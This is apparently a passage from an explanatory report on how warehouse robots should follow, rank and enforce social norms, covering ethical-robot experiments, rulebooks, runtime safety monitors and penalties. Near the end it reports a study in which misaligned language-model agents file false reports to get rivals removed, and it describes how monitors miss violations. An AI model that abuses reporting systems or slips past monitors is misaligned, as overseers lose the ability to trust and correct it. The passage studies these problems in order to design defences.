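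Sensors on the hand recorded sweating and heartbeat, but because of faults, only 25 people's data were usable. Players' skin conductance peaked more often when the robot broke a norm than when they had been reading quietly. Players facing the honest robot showed no such increase. There was a hint of the same pattern in heart-rate variability, but it was not statistically significant. Lawrence and colleagues interpret the readings as stress, but excitement produces them too, and on video the players facing the cheating robot showed more amusement as well as more anger and surprise.

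The fall in trust may be justified. A robot that rams fragile boxes deserves less trust, and a worker who has seen it do so is right to keep her distance.

Researchers disagree about whether breaking norms makes a robot seem more like a being with intentions. Doheny, Salomons and colleagues had 80 people play 30 rounds of rock-paper-scissors with a robot. People reacted strongly when it cheated, cursed or insulted them, but only cheating made it seem more intentional. Frazier, McCurry and colleagues, who used videos, found that people attributed more agency to a robot when it followed norms, and trusted it more. The results may differ because cheating to win looks deliberate, whereas viewers can attribute a robot's bad manners to a malfunction.

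### What a human shape leads people to expect

Designers often worry that a human shape leads people to expect more than the robot can do. Lawrence's review of earlier research mentions studies in which humanlike design raised expectations of both ability and good manners. *When Expressive Humanoid Robots Are Awkward, People Become Wary, Study Says*, a researcher's account in the trade magazine IMPO, reports that people tend to see a motionless robot's mistake as mechanical but judge an animated robot's mistake as they would a person's. By that account, workers would be less forgiving of a dropped box if the humanoid that dropped it nods and smiles at them.

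However, people don't treat a robot with arms just as they would a person. Dragan and Srinivasa found that viewers expected a human hand to reach in a straight line, but disagreed about how HERB, a two-armed wheeled robot, would reach. The researchers then questioned five more people, who each expected a different path. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another thought it could move only one joint at a time. If anything, these people underestimated the robot. None of this research compared what people expect of a full-size walking humanoid with what it can do, so the worry is reasonable but unproven.

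People can overtrust a robot, relying on it more than its performance justifies, even when it doesn't look human. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues had a wheeled robot guide people to a room, and then the researchers set off a smoke alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot's directions, although it had just guided half of them badly. The label on its side, "Emergency Guide Robot", may have been enough to give it authority. People in a smoky building have little time to think, so the result may not apply to routine work.

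In the aisle, the worker might overtrust the humanoid's grip and put her foot under a box it seems to have hold of. Legible motion would not protect her, and might even make things worse, because it shows which box the humanoid is reaching for but not whether its fingers can bear the weight. The humanoid could reduce the risk by lifting each box a centimetre or two and checking its grip before moving the box near her.

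### Correcting people and refusing orders

A robot should refuse some requests, such as stacking boxes in front of a fire exit, and its wording affects how the person takes the refusal. Jackson, Wen and Williams (*Tact in Noncompliance*, 2019) argue that the bluntness of a refusal should match the seriousness of the request. When the two didn't match in their experiment, people found the robot too polite, too direct or too harsh, and liked it less.

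The worker at the fire exit has probably just not noticed where she is, so the robot only needs to say, "That would block the exit. Shall I use the bay?" If someone tells the humanoid to drop a box on a colleague, it should say plainly, "No, that would injure him," because a softer answer might suggest that the request was nearly acceptable. The robot has to judge how serious a request is before it can choose its tone, and current models often get this kind of norm judgement wrong.

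A robot's tact may affect people differently when they deal with the robot themselves than when they watch it. Strait, Canning and Scheutz (2014), in *Let Me Tell You!*, studied robots that gave advice. Earlier research had asked only observers, and found that robots benefit from the same polite phrasing as people. Those results did not necessarily carry over to people who received the advice themselves, and the robot's appearance and distance also made a difference. Designers should therefore test the humanoid's corrections in person with the staff who will hear them.

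A robot should always obey a command to stop, however rude the wording. A company might program its robots to ignore commands that contain swearing, to encourage good manners. But a worker whose hand is caught between a box and a shelf is likely to swear when she tells a humanoid to stop, and it still has to obey her.

### When more etiquette stops helping

There is some evidence that people accept a robot more readily the more norms it follows. Ikeda, Higger and colleagues, in *Overlapping Social Navigation Principles*, showed 166 people four videos of a four-legged robot, about the size of a large dog, meeting someone in a corridor. In one video, the robot kept right, moved at a moderate speed and pointed its arm where it was going. Each of the other videos left out one of these behaviours. People ranked the robot that did all three best and the one that walked down the middle worst. They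 even thought the robot in the middle was less safe than one that kept right but moved more than twice as fast, at up to 1.3 metres per second.

Two features of the videos may have exaggerated the effect. Viewers first watched people keeping right in a corridor, which would have reminded them of the norm. The corridor was also only 1.5 metres wide, so a robot in the middle left less room to pass, and viewers may have minded that more than the breach of etiquette. Meeting an 80-kilogram walking humanoid is also very different from watching a smaller robot on a screen, and speed might matter more to someone the humanoid could fall on.

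Other evidence suggests that the benefits of good behavior are limited. In Lawrence's experiment, the well-behaved robot seemed no warmer than the one that stole, and its opponents commented mostly on practical matters such as its speed. Some etiquette that is normal in one group also offends another. A humanoid that offered every worker a handshake would embarrass those whose religion discourages touching the opposite sex.

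The strongest objection is that imitating human etiquette can disturb people. If a humanoid looks sorry after bumping someone, she may judge it as she would a person, and if it bumps her again in the same way, the apology seems false. If IMPO's account is right, a plain status light would cause less offence, because she would still treat the bump as a technical fault. The argument still needs a direct test, in which people work for weeks beside full-size humanoids that differ only in how much human etiquette they imitate.

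Until then, a warehouse would do best to start with the norms that help people coordinate, such as passing on a consistent side or releasing a box at the right moment, which are useful even if nobody notices them. Greetings, apologies and small talk have less certain benefits, and they take time. If a humanoid handed over 200 boxes a shift and added three seconds of pleasantries to each handover, it would take ten minutes of the worker's day.

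## What should a robot do when its rules conflict?

A worker carrying a box is walking backwards down an aisle, towards a pallet on the floor. The humanoid beside her has a rule against pushing people. If it follows the rule, she will probably fall over the pallet, but putting out an arm to stop her would break the rule and might bruise her.

A robot can cause harm by injuring someone with its own movement, or allow harm by failing to prevent an injury it could have prevented. Asimov's first law covers both, but limits on speed, distance and force cover only harm that a robot causes. A carrier robot that stands still while a worker falls therefore satisfies all of those limits.

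The ban on causing harm is easier to obey than the duty to prevent it. A carrier can nearly always avoid causing harm by stopping, although a walking humanoid may fall if it stops badly. The duty to prevent harm has no obvious limit, and a humanoid that followed it literally would spend its shift watching for accidents. The robot must also predict what would happen if it didn't intervene. If the worker has seen the pallet and is about to step round it, the humanoid's arm bruises her without preventing an accident.

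### Blocking the way to a hole

In *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), Winfield, Blum and Liu built a robot that acts to prevent harm. They began with a thought experiment in which a robot and a person are both heading for a hole. The robot simulates each of its possible actions and scores the danger to itself and the person from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Result |
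|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 10 | Person falls in |
| Go straight on | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Turn right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Person falls in |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here it turns right and bumps into her.

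This rule puts harm the robot causes and harm it allows on the same scale. It also treats the forecast as certain. If the person had a 30% chance of falling in, her expected danger would be 3, and a bump scored at 4 would be worse than doing nothing. With these scores, the robot should intervene only if the chance of a fall is above 40%.

In the experiment, a small wheeled robot acted as the rescuer and a second one stood in for the person. The second robot could avoid obstacles but could not detect the hole, a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. Twice a second, the rescuer's software simulated about 30 possible moves, each 10 seconds ahead, with the other robot continuing in a straight line. A laptop ran the simulation and a tracking system supplied the robots' positions, so the rescuer did not have to detect the danger with its own sensors.

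On its own, the rescuer avoided the hole every time. When the second robot headed for the hole, the rescuer left its route and drove close enough to trigger the second robot's obstacle avoidance, which turned that robot away. This worked in every run, though Winfield and colleagues do not give the number.

### Two in danger at once

The researchers then sent two robots towards the hole at about the same time. Over 33 runs, the rescuer saved one robot in 16, both in 3 and neither in 14, according to the blog post *on internal models part 2 ethical robot* (Winfield, 2014).

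The robot had time to save at least one of the other two, but sometimes it started towards one, detected the danger to the other and turned round, and by then it was too late to save either. The software recalculated the best action every half second and kept no record of its previous choice. When the two dangers were almost equal, a tiny change in position could reverse its choice. The successes were partly luck, because the robots never started at exactly the same place and time, and sometimes the software detected one danger clearly before the other.

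Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a tie-breaking rule because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should choose it. Without one, the rescuer saved nobody in 42% of runs. Even a coin toss at the start would probably have done better, and it would have been fair to both of those in danger. A reader replying to Winfield quoted a similar remedy from Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn*, in which a robot facing two equally bad choices picks one at random and sticks to it.

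In slides for a 2015 workshop, *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, Winfield, Blum and Liu call sticking to the first decision "just as bad". It can be if circumstances change. A rescuer committed to one person would keep blocking her after she had stopped on her own, while the other person fell into the hole. But the verdict seems too harsh for the hole experiment, where commitment would usually have saved someone. In Yang and colleagues' crossing game, one of the opponents was a program that decided once, near the crossing point, whether to rush or yield, and then kept to that decision to avoid confusing the other player.

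### The humanoid rescuer

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, moved the experiment to two Nao humanoids, which are about 60 centimetres tall. They ranked Asimov's laws in order, with human safety first, then obedience, then the robot's own safety. The software scored the person's safety as

1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

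where d is the predicted final distance in metres between the person and the hazard. If the score was 0.75 or less, which means a distance of about 36 centimetres or less, the software ignored the robot's orders and its own safety when it scored that action.

Four experiments of five trials each tested which laws took priority. With nobody in danger and no orders, the robot abandoned a dangerous preset goal and went to a safe one. When the other humanoid ordered it to the dangerous place, it obeyed. When that humanoid walked towards danger, the robot blocked its path, although this brought the robot closer to the hazard. In the last experiment, the robot had orders to go elsewhere, but it blocked the other humanoid before carrying them out.

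The software intervened only when the best option scored at least 0.2 more than the next best, to limit needless changes of action. *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) describes five trials in which two humanoids walked towards danger and the rescuer ran the same code as before. In three of them, the rescuer still set off towards one humanoid and then switched to the other.

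Some versions of the rescuer could also call out "danger!". If the other robot replied that it had understood, the rescuer stopped treating it as unaware of the hazard and let it go on. This is the best idea in the series for the aisle, because a warning does not itself hurt anyone and lets the worker correct the humanoid's prediction. None of these experiments included a real person, who might not hear the warning or might jump the wrong way.

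### Ranking the rules

The humanoid's three laws form a short ranked list. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) extends ranking to the many rules that a self-driving car needs. Each rule scores every possible outcome, with zero for full compliance and higher numbers for worse violations. A collision rule might use the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies as its score, so that a car that cannot avoid hitting a person still brakes as hard as it can. Even if every outcome is bad, the system picks the least bad one.

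Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y does, y breaks some higher-ranked rule more badly. When all the rules are ranked in a single list, this works like alphabetical order. The robot compares the outcomes on the top rule first and moves to the next rule only if they tie. If avoiding a crash ranks above staying on one side of a double line, a car may cross the line to avoid a crash, however far it has to cross.

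The way a robot ranks its rules can change the outcome. In one test, a car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles appeared 12 metres ahead, one driving the wrong way in the car's lane and the other in the opposite lane. The car needed about 12.9 metres to stop, so it could not avoid a collision. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where the longer path gave it more room to brake and made the impact slower. When avoiding collisions that were its own fault took priority over avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle. The second ranking kept the car blameless but led to a faster crash, which is hard to defend if people are inside.

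### Weighing violations

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, add up violations instead. They write each norm as a temporal logic formula and give it a weight. The robot may suspend a norm at any step, for a penalty equal to the norm's weight, and it plans to keep the total penalty as low as possible. Later penalties count slightly less, by a factor of 0.99 per step.

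Their simulated vacuum cleaner has four weighted norms: keeping the rooms clean (1), not interrupting people (5), avoiding damage to itself (200), and not injuring people or allowing them to be injured (40,000). Harm by action and harm by inaction therefore have the same weight.

In one scenario, there is broken glass on the floor. The glass will damage the robot if it cleans it up, and injure a person who walks in. The person has a 12.5% chance of entering at each step, so leaving the glass for even one step costs at least

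1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001

Cleaning it up costs 200, so the robot damages itself. In another scenario the robot can warn the person, who is on the phone. That costs

5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 1/(1 − 0.99) ≈ 104

The first part is the penalty for interrupting, given an 80% chance that the call is still going on. The other 100 is the penalty for leaving the floor dirty forever. The robot gives the warning and leaves the glass.

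That choice depends on how much later penalties shrink at each step, a number that has nothing to do with ethics. If the factor were 0.995 instead of 0.99, leaving the floor dirty for ever would carry a penalty of 200 and the warning would carry about 204 in total, so the robot would clean up the glass and damage itself. Kasenberg and Scheutz accept that it is debatable whether future wrongs should count for less at all.

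The method also slows down as norms are added. Each norm can be kept or suspended, so 10 norms give 1,024 combinations at every step and 20 give more than a million. Censi and colleagues estimate that fully covering the driving rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules.

### One case, two methods

A carrier is coming down the aisle when the worker steps out from behind a rack. It can squeeze past her (option A), with a 1% risk of injuring her. Or it can swerve into the other carrier (option B), which certainly damages both machines but leaves only a 0.1% risk that a falling crate injures her.

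| Method | Option A | Option B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking, with injury first | 1% risk | 0.1% risk | B |
| Weights of 100 for injury, 1 for a crash | 1.0 | 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 | A |
| Weights of 200 for injury, 1 for a crash | 2.0 | 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 | B |

The choice switches from option A to option B when the injury weight rises above about 111. If the same situation arose 1,000 times, option A would injure about ten people, while option B would injure one and cause 1,000 crashes. Choosing B therefore means accepting about 111 crashes for each injury avoided. With an injury weight of 100, which may sound high, ten injury-free crashes count as much as a tenth of an injury.

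Mistakes in the risk estimate matter as much as the weights. If the carrier's software estimated the risk of squeezing past at 0.5% instead of 1%, option A would score 1.0 and win even with a weight of 200. Ranking would still choose B, because it depends only on which risk is greater. Ranking is therefore safer when the estimates are rough.

A strict ranking would make the carrier crash even to cut the injury risk from 0.1001% to 0.1%. Almost any movement carries some risk, so a carrier that compared tiny risks exactly would hardly ever leave its charging station. The remedy is to count very small risks as zero, much as the clearance rule in Censi and colleagues' system ignores distances beyond a set minimum. But the threshold has to depend on the number of movements. A fleet that made a million moves a year, each with an injury risk just under one in 100,000, would still injure almost ten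 people a year.

Designers can also combine the two methods. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest ranking norms first and using weights only among norms of equal rank, and designers using rulebooks can merge equally ranked rules into a weighted sum. For the aisle, injury to people should rank alone at the top, with a low threshold. Crashes, late crates and blocked shelves can share a lower rank, where it makes sense to weigh them against each other.

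### Exceptions instead of priorities

*Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) tries to remove conflicts from the rules themselves. Its method looks for a set of norms that don't contradict each other and that includes the most important and relevant ones. The paper's example is a shop assistant whose duties and prohibitions conflict. The method can modify a norm as well as keep or remove it, so a duty could apply for part of the day instead of being removed entirely.

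*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) addresses conflicting instructions that people give a robot over time. Its program, SocialBot, treats a norm as binding unless it can derive an exception. If a worker says "never block the fire exit" and later adds "except while you're holding up a falling rack", the program only needs to add the exception, not rewrite the first norm. In tests on dialogues, the program updated its norms correctly and its plans followed them. A warehouse would still have to limit who can add exceptions, or a driver in a hurry could add one that lets a carrier robot exceed its speed limit.

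In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis on agents that learn to follow norms, an exception stops a norm from applying, so a robot that acts against it commits no violation. When ranking or weights override a norm instead, breaking it still counts as a violation. Overriding is better when the lower norm protects something real. A humanoid that grabs the worker's arm to stop her fall should still grip as gently as it can, and a blanket exception to the contact rule would give it no reason to.

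Designers can't write every exception in advance, so robots will also have to settle some conflicts on the spot. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, includes conflicts between two residents, conflicts between a request and the safety rules, and cases where someone is standing in a doorway the robot needs to go through. The robot has to deal with the conflict rather than simply carry out one side's request. *NormAct* covers a narrower set of conflicts, between the robot's stated goal and a norm that nobody has mentioned.

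### Who may set the weights

In the carrier example, the worker bears the injury and the warehouse owner pays for the crash. An owner who could set the injury weight at 100 instead of 200 would avoid damaging two carriers each time, at the worker's risk. Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulation should set priorities about safety and liability after public debate, and that manufacturers should decide only the details.

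Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, show how someone with access to a robot's settings can turn it from helping to competing or doing harm. They had a Nao humanoid help another robot, again standing in for a person, to choose the correct one of two buttons. The helper predicted which button the other robot was heading for and pointed to the correct one if necessary. After a change to a single line of code, the helper went to the correct button itself and took the reward. After another change to that line, it pointed to the wrong button, so the other robot lost the game and the helper gained nothing.

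They conclude that users should be unable to adjust a robot's ethical settings. They also doubt whether safety-critical robots should make explicit ethical decisions at all, because hackers could reach the settings too. But even without explicit weights, a carrier that always brakes and never swerves has a priority hidden in its code, where nobody can question it. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues propose a separate software layer for ethical reasoning that people can inspect and verify. In the warehouse, it would be sensible for regulators and workers' representatives to fix the priority of injuries and for the owner to set the weights for damage and delay, with every change logged.

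Public debate may not produce clear answers. When Abrams and colleagues had people check their test questions, people agreed less on some norms, including the norm of cleaning up hazards first. The test explicitly ranks hazards above dirty items, so a robot that followed this ranking would sometimes act against the judgement of the people around it.

### Rules that nobody has ranked

Rulebooks don't have to rank every pair of rules. In one example, Censi and colleagues leave staying in the lane and keeping a distance from a parked vehicle unranked. A car that passes close to the vehicle within its lane is then neither better nor worse than one that crosses the line to give it more room. Developers rank the remaining rules before the car drives. In the example, the planner crossed the line when distance ranked higher and stayed in the lane when the lane rule did. Censi and colleagues consider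 it an advantage that rules can be left unranked, because regulators can set the priorities that matter and leave the rest to each manufacturer.

Leaving rules unranked is more dangerous when robots from different manufacturers share a floor. Suppose a warehouse's rulebook says that no carrier may move within a metre of a person and that nothing may stand in front of the fire exit, but doesn't rank the two rules. Two carriers are waiting one behind the other in front of the exit when a worker walks up beside them. The front carrier's software gives priority to the first rule, so it stays still. The rear carrier's software gives priority to clearing the exit, so it pulls out around the front carrier, into the space where the worker is standing. She could have walked round them if both had stayed still, and if both had driven slowly forward in line, they would have cleared the exit without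 turning towards her. The rulebook allowed each carrier's choice, but the two choices together put her in danger.

Giving both carriers the same complete ranking would solve this case, but identical software isn't always enough. Winfield tested two robots that approached each other running the same prediction software, each assuming the other would go straight on. They passed without trouble in four of five runs, but in the fifth they turned into each other's path at the same moment and had to resolve the conflict before they could pass.

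A shared rule can make a rescue worse. If two humanoids see two people in danger and both follow the rule "help the person on the left", they go to the same person. If each picks at random, they still choose the same person half the time. The robots need to share priorities but help different people, so one has to announce whom it is helping and the other has to take that into account. Kasenberg and Scheutz left robot teams for future work, and the rescue experiments never had more than one rescuer.

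## What happens when a robot in the team breaks the rules?

Ranking the rules doesn't guarantee that every robot follows them. Suppose a visiting carrier from another supplier keeps driving through the handover gap because going round it takes 20 seconds longer. The warehouse can block the move, stop the carrier partway or penalise it afterwards. Each option requires detecting the violation, but the warehouse will miss some violations and sometimes stop or penalise a carrier that did nothing wrong.

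### A monitor outside the planner

A planner that has overlooked a rule is likely to overlook it again when it checks its own plan. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts the checks in a separate layer between the planner and the motors. The planner can only propose an action. The layer checks whether the robot may use that skill in that place, then whether the action stays within limits on force, speed and location. It can allow the action, deny it, refer it to a person or change it, for example by lowering the speed. Once the action starts, a runtime monitor keeps checking it and can pause or stop it.

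Because the motors accept commands only from this layer, no action reaches them unchecked. The checks took less than a microsecond in simulation, and Qin and colleagues expect messages between programs on a real robot to add as much as half a millisecond. They still leave the fastest reflexes, such as collision avoidance with barrier functions, to the robot's controller. The design doesn't suit a learned policy that turns camera images straight into movement, because such a policy produces no separate action for the layer to check.

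The researchers tested the layer in 1,000 trials on a simulated robot arm with a mobile base. It stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions, such as entering a forbidden zone, compared with 59.5% for a fixed list of rules. Two rival designs that check plans only in advance also stopped 96.2%, but they had no means of detecting violations that arose during an action that had started legally. The runtime monitor detected 61.3% of these.

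Detection varied by type of violation. The monitor detected 73.5% of cases of excessive speed and 50.3% of entries into forbidden zones, but only 24.8% of cases in which a person came too close. The last figure follows from the simulation's settings. The monitor had a fixed chance of detecting a violation, from 30% to 90% depending on the type of site, and it checked for people at only one of the four types. A 90% chance of detection in a quarter of the trials gives 22.5%, close to the measured rate. The test therefore provides almost no evidence of how well a real camera would detect a worker, but it does show that a monitor detects only the violations it is set to check for. If a warehouse labels an aisle "machines only" at night and a cleaner walks in, a monitor that is not set to check for people there will miss her. Person detection should stay on everywhere, even if this causes some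 needless stops.

A missed violation often continues, which gives the monitor another chance. If each check has probability s of detecting it, the probability after k checks is

1 − (1 − s)^k

If s is 25%, five checks give a 76% chance of detection. At 20 checks a second, five checks take a quarter of a second, during which a carrier moving at 1 metre per second travels 25 centimetres. But the formula assumes that the checks fail independently. If a rack hides the worker's arm from the camera, all five checks miss it for the same reason.

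The layer rejected no legitimate requests in these trials, but the simulated rules had clear boundaries, and Qin and colleagues expect false rejections in real use. Stopping a robot also doesn't fix the problem it caused. A carrier that halts inside the handover gap is still in the way, and in the simulation, attempts to return the robot to an earlier safe state succeeded only 53.3% of the time.

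### What a penalty means to a machine

*NormGym* subtracts a penalty from the reward during training. Such a penalty affects only a robot that is still learning. A carrier whose software is fixed will keep driving through the gap, however large a penalty is logged.

The traffic manager could instead give the carrier fewer crates or a lower place in the queue. This affects the carrier's choices only if its planner treats lost work as something to avoid and connects the loss with the violation. Excluding the carrier from the floor keeps it out of the gap however its planner works.

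Charging the supplier a fee when its robot breaks a rule gives the people who can rewrite the software a reason to make the robot comply. This may be the most effective sanction for the visiting carrier, because the warehouse can't change the carrier's planner. Who pays if the carrier injures someone is a separate question of liability.

Sanctions can also be repairs. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) describes a laboratory plant that fills yoghurt bottles. One software agent controls a valve and estimates how fast the liquid flows, and another checks the bottles. If the valve agent's record becomes poor, the checking agent corrects the flow estimate. After three violations in a row, it starts the valve's cleaning procedure, since dried yoghurt may be blocking the flow. After five, the plant stops sending orders to that filling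 station or asks a person to repair it.

This sequence would work better in the aisle than fines. A carrier might get a corrected map after entering the gap once, a sensor check after three entries, and a trip to the workshop after five. Yan and colleagues implemented their scheme in software but left trials at the real plant for later.

### How large a penalty has to be

Deterrence is possible if a robot's planner compares costs. Let g be what the robot gains from a violation, s the size of the penalty, p the chance that a violator receives it, and f the chance that a compliant robot receives it by mistake. A violator gains g − ps on average, while a compliant robot loses fs. Complying is the better choice if

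−fs > g − ps

which rearranges to

(p − f)s > g

For the shortcut through the handover, g is 20 seconds. If the monitor penalises 10% of violators and 2% of compliant carriers, the penalty has to exceed 20/(0.10 − 0.02) = 250 seconds. It could be time spent waiting outside the aisle. With a 250-second penalty, a carrier that always takes the long way round loses an average of 0.02 × 250 = 5 seconds per pass to mistaken penalties.

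| Violators penalised | Compliant carriers penalised | Penalty must exceed | Average cost to a compliant carrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 200 s | 0 s |
| 10% | 2% | 250 s | 5 s |
| 20% | 4% | 125 s | 5 s |
| 50% | 2% | 42 s | 0.8 s |
| 10% | 8% | 1,000 s | 80 s |
| 10% | 10% | No penalty works | – |

At the smallest penalty that deters violations, a compliant carrier's expected penalty is g/(p/f − 1), which for a given g depends only on the ratio of p to f. If p and f both double, the smallest deterrent penalty halves and the compliant carrier's expected penalty stays the same. Making a warehouse's monitor more sensitive therefore helps compliant carriers only if true detections rise by a larger proportion than false ones.

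The lost time also comes in a few long penalties, which the average doesn't show. A compliant carrier that makes 100 passes in a shift can expect two mistaken penalties of 250 seconds each. Each one uses up more than 40% of the ten minutes allowed for a crate, so it also delays the people at the packing bench.

Yan and colleagues mention earlier software agents that weigh the consequences of a violation against the chance of detection in much this way. A real planner may have no estimate of either chance, or no way to represent a penalty that arrives an hour later. The condition also permits a violation when the robot gains enough from it. A penalty of 250 seconds stops a carrier that would save less than 20 seconds, but not one that would save 30. That may be acceptable for queue-jumping at a doorway. For a rule that protects the worker's arms, the warehouse needs a barrier or a safety filter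 that blocks the move however much time it would save.

### Learning from penalties on others

A penalty can also teach robots that didn't receive it. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) studied this in simulated games. In one, agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of it there is, so all the agents benefit if they plant the same colour. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries and the other half from green, and every agent would rather eat than plant.

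Agents can punish each other with a beam. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it. A second hit while the mark lasts removes the target for 25 steps and deducts 10 points from its score. Every agent receives a record of each chance to punish, which includes what the potential punisher saw and whether it fired.

Each agent uses this record to train a classifier that predicts whether the group would disapprove of what another agent has been doing. An agent earns a bonus for punishing behavior that its classifier marks as disapproved, and loses twice as much for punishing anything else. The designers don't specify which behavior is wrong.

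Groups with the classifier settled on one colour more often and collected more reward than groups without it. They punished other agents about as often in the berry game and more often in a second game, about cleaning up pollution, so the improvement came from which agents they punished. In the second game, agents that learned only from punishments they had witnessed did better than agents with no classifier, but not as well as agents with the full public record.

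A warehouse could copy the public record by sharing one log of penalties among all its carriers. A new carrier could then learn about the handover gap without driving through it. This would work only if the carrier's software can learn from others' penalties, which the language models in *NormGym* hardly did.

Groups that learn this way can also settle on a bad norm. Some groups enforced the planting of blue berries, which no agent preferred, because agents happened to plant blue early on and the classifiers reinforced the pattern. In the aisle, carriers might start by penalising any carrier that holds up the queue, including one that has stopped for the worker. The classifiers would then mark stopping for her as a violation. Designers therefore have to fix safety rules in advance and let carriers learn only matters such as where to queue.

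Successful enforcement may also weaken a norm. When Vinitsky and colleagues let the classifiers keep learning, the group's reward rose sharply and then fell. They couldn't establish why, but one possibility is that once agents stopped misbehaving, the record no longer included punishments of that conduct, and the classifiers lost what they had learned. The researchers avoided the decline by freezing the classifiers after a set time, but frozen classifiers can't adapt when the rules change.

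### When robots report each other

Cameras can't cover every aisle, so a warehouse might let robots report violations they detect. In July 2026, Ye and Steinhardt tested peer reporting in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, using language models in simulations rather than robots. The agents competed to write popular adverts, give the chatbot answers that users preferred, or catch fish in a shared lake. All received written norms and could report one another.

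Half of the agents in each group were good. The rest were models that either had learned to misbehave from training on bad advice and insecure code or had prompts ranging from "win at all costs" to explicit instructions to abuse the reporting system. The simplest system removed any agent as soon as another agent reported it.

In the advert and chatbot competitions, the models trained on bad advice filed many false reports, although nobody had trained them to do so, and good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing simulation, the same models reported mostly real offenders. This is probably because an agent that competes for votes gains from removing any rival, while an agent that shares a lake gains most from removing those that overfish. Carriers from rival suppliers that compete for the same crates have the same incentive as the advertisers. Carriers that all need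 one doorway are closer to the fishers, because each gains from reporting whichever carrier is really blocking it.

Ye and Steinhardt then compared the simplest system with four others. In one, a small language model checked each report before removing anyone. Another used the same check but removed the reporter if the report was wrong. The last two gave each agent a reputation for reliable reporting,

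r = (2 + v) / (3 + v + w)

where v is the number of its reports that the checker upheld and w the number that it rejected. A newcomer starts at 2/3. The system adds up the reputations of everyone who reports the same agent and runs a check only when the total reaches 2/3, so reports from unreliable agents carry little weight.

An agent can exploit this version by mixing true reports with false ones. After ten of each, its reputation is 12/23, or 0.52, and two more reports are enough to trigger a check. In the last version, each rejected report counts for more than the one before. If the first counts as 3, the second as 6 and so on, ten rejected reports count as 165. The same agent's reputation would then be 12/178, or 0.07, and it would need ten reports to trigger a check.

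The researchers scored each system on how well it removed bad agents while keeping good ones. Removing agents at random would score 1. The researchers tried 12 combinations of competition and bad agent.

| System | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Check each report | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| Reputation | 1.25 | 7.65 |
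| Reputation with escalating penalties | 1.77 | 4.47 |

Removing anyone reported did worse than chance in five of the 12 combinations. Removing false reporters worked very well against agents instructed to abuse the system, but also removed good agents that had made honest mistakes. The escalating version never had the highest peak, but it came first or second in 11 combinations. A warehouse that doesn't know what kind of misbehaviour to expect would do best with that version.

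These results don't transfer directly to a warehouse floor. Every simulated agent was either good or bad, nobody tried to fool the checking model, and removing an agent took no effort. A real carrier that is removed from the team still has to drive away or wait for someone to move it. But a warehouse often has better evidence than a language model's reading of a text. If a carrier reports that another entered the handover gap, position logs can usually show whether it did, as long as the data doesn't come only from the accused carrier.

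### Outvoting a faulty robot

A robot can also send false reports about its surroundings. Suppose five robots need to agree on how far along the aisle a fallen pallet lies. One robot estimates 12.0 metres, and its neighbours report 11.8, 12.1, 12.3 and 30. The plain average is 15.6, so a single bad report moves the result by more than 3 metres.

Researchers in swarm robotics, which studies large groups of simple robots, call a robot that breaks the team's rules Byzantine, whether it is faulty or hostile. *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks*, a 2025 paper on keeping a team's communications robust, uses a standard rule to limit a Byzantine robot's influence. Each robot compares its neighbours' values with its own. It discards the F largest values above its own and the F smallest below it, where F is the number of Byzantine robots the team wants to tolerate. If there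 are fewer than F values on either side, it discards all the values on that side. It then averages the remaining values with its own, and the process repeats.

With F at 1, the robot in the example discards 30 and 11.8, then averages the remaining 12.0, 12.1 and 12.3 to get 12.1 metres. This loses one honest report, but the robot doesn't have to identify the false one.

According to *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022), the cooperative robots then agree on a value between their own lowest and highest starting values. A Byzantine robot can still shift the result within that range. The guarantee also requires a well-connected communication network. Roughly, however the robots are divided into groups, enough of them must have at least F + 1 links outside their own group. Two carriers on their own can't use the method, because each would discard the other's report.

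The rule fails if there are more bad reports than F allows. If the neighbours report 11.8, 12.1, 30 and 30, one of the false values remains and the average comes to 18 metres. An attacker can send both false reports from one robot by giving it a fake second identity. *Crowd Vetting* (2020) describes a simulated network that could tolerate only one adversary, and fake identities were enough to exceed that limit. It proposes that robots work together to identify the fakes before averaging the reports.

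Shared faults have the same effect as fake identities. Three carriers with the same outdated map will all report the same wrong position, and the rule will count these as three independent reports. In a mixed fleet, it would be safer to combine the reports from each supplier's robots into one before comparing suppliers.

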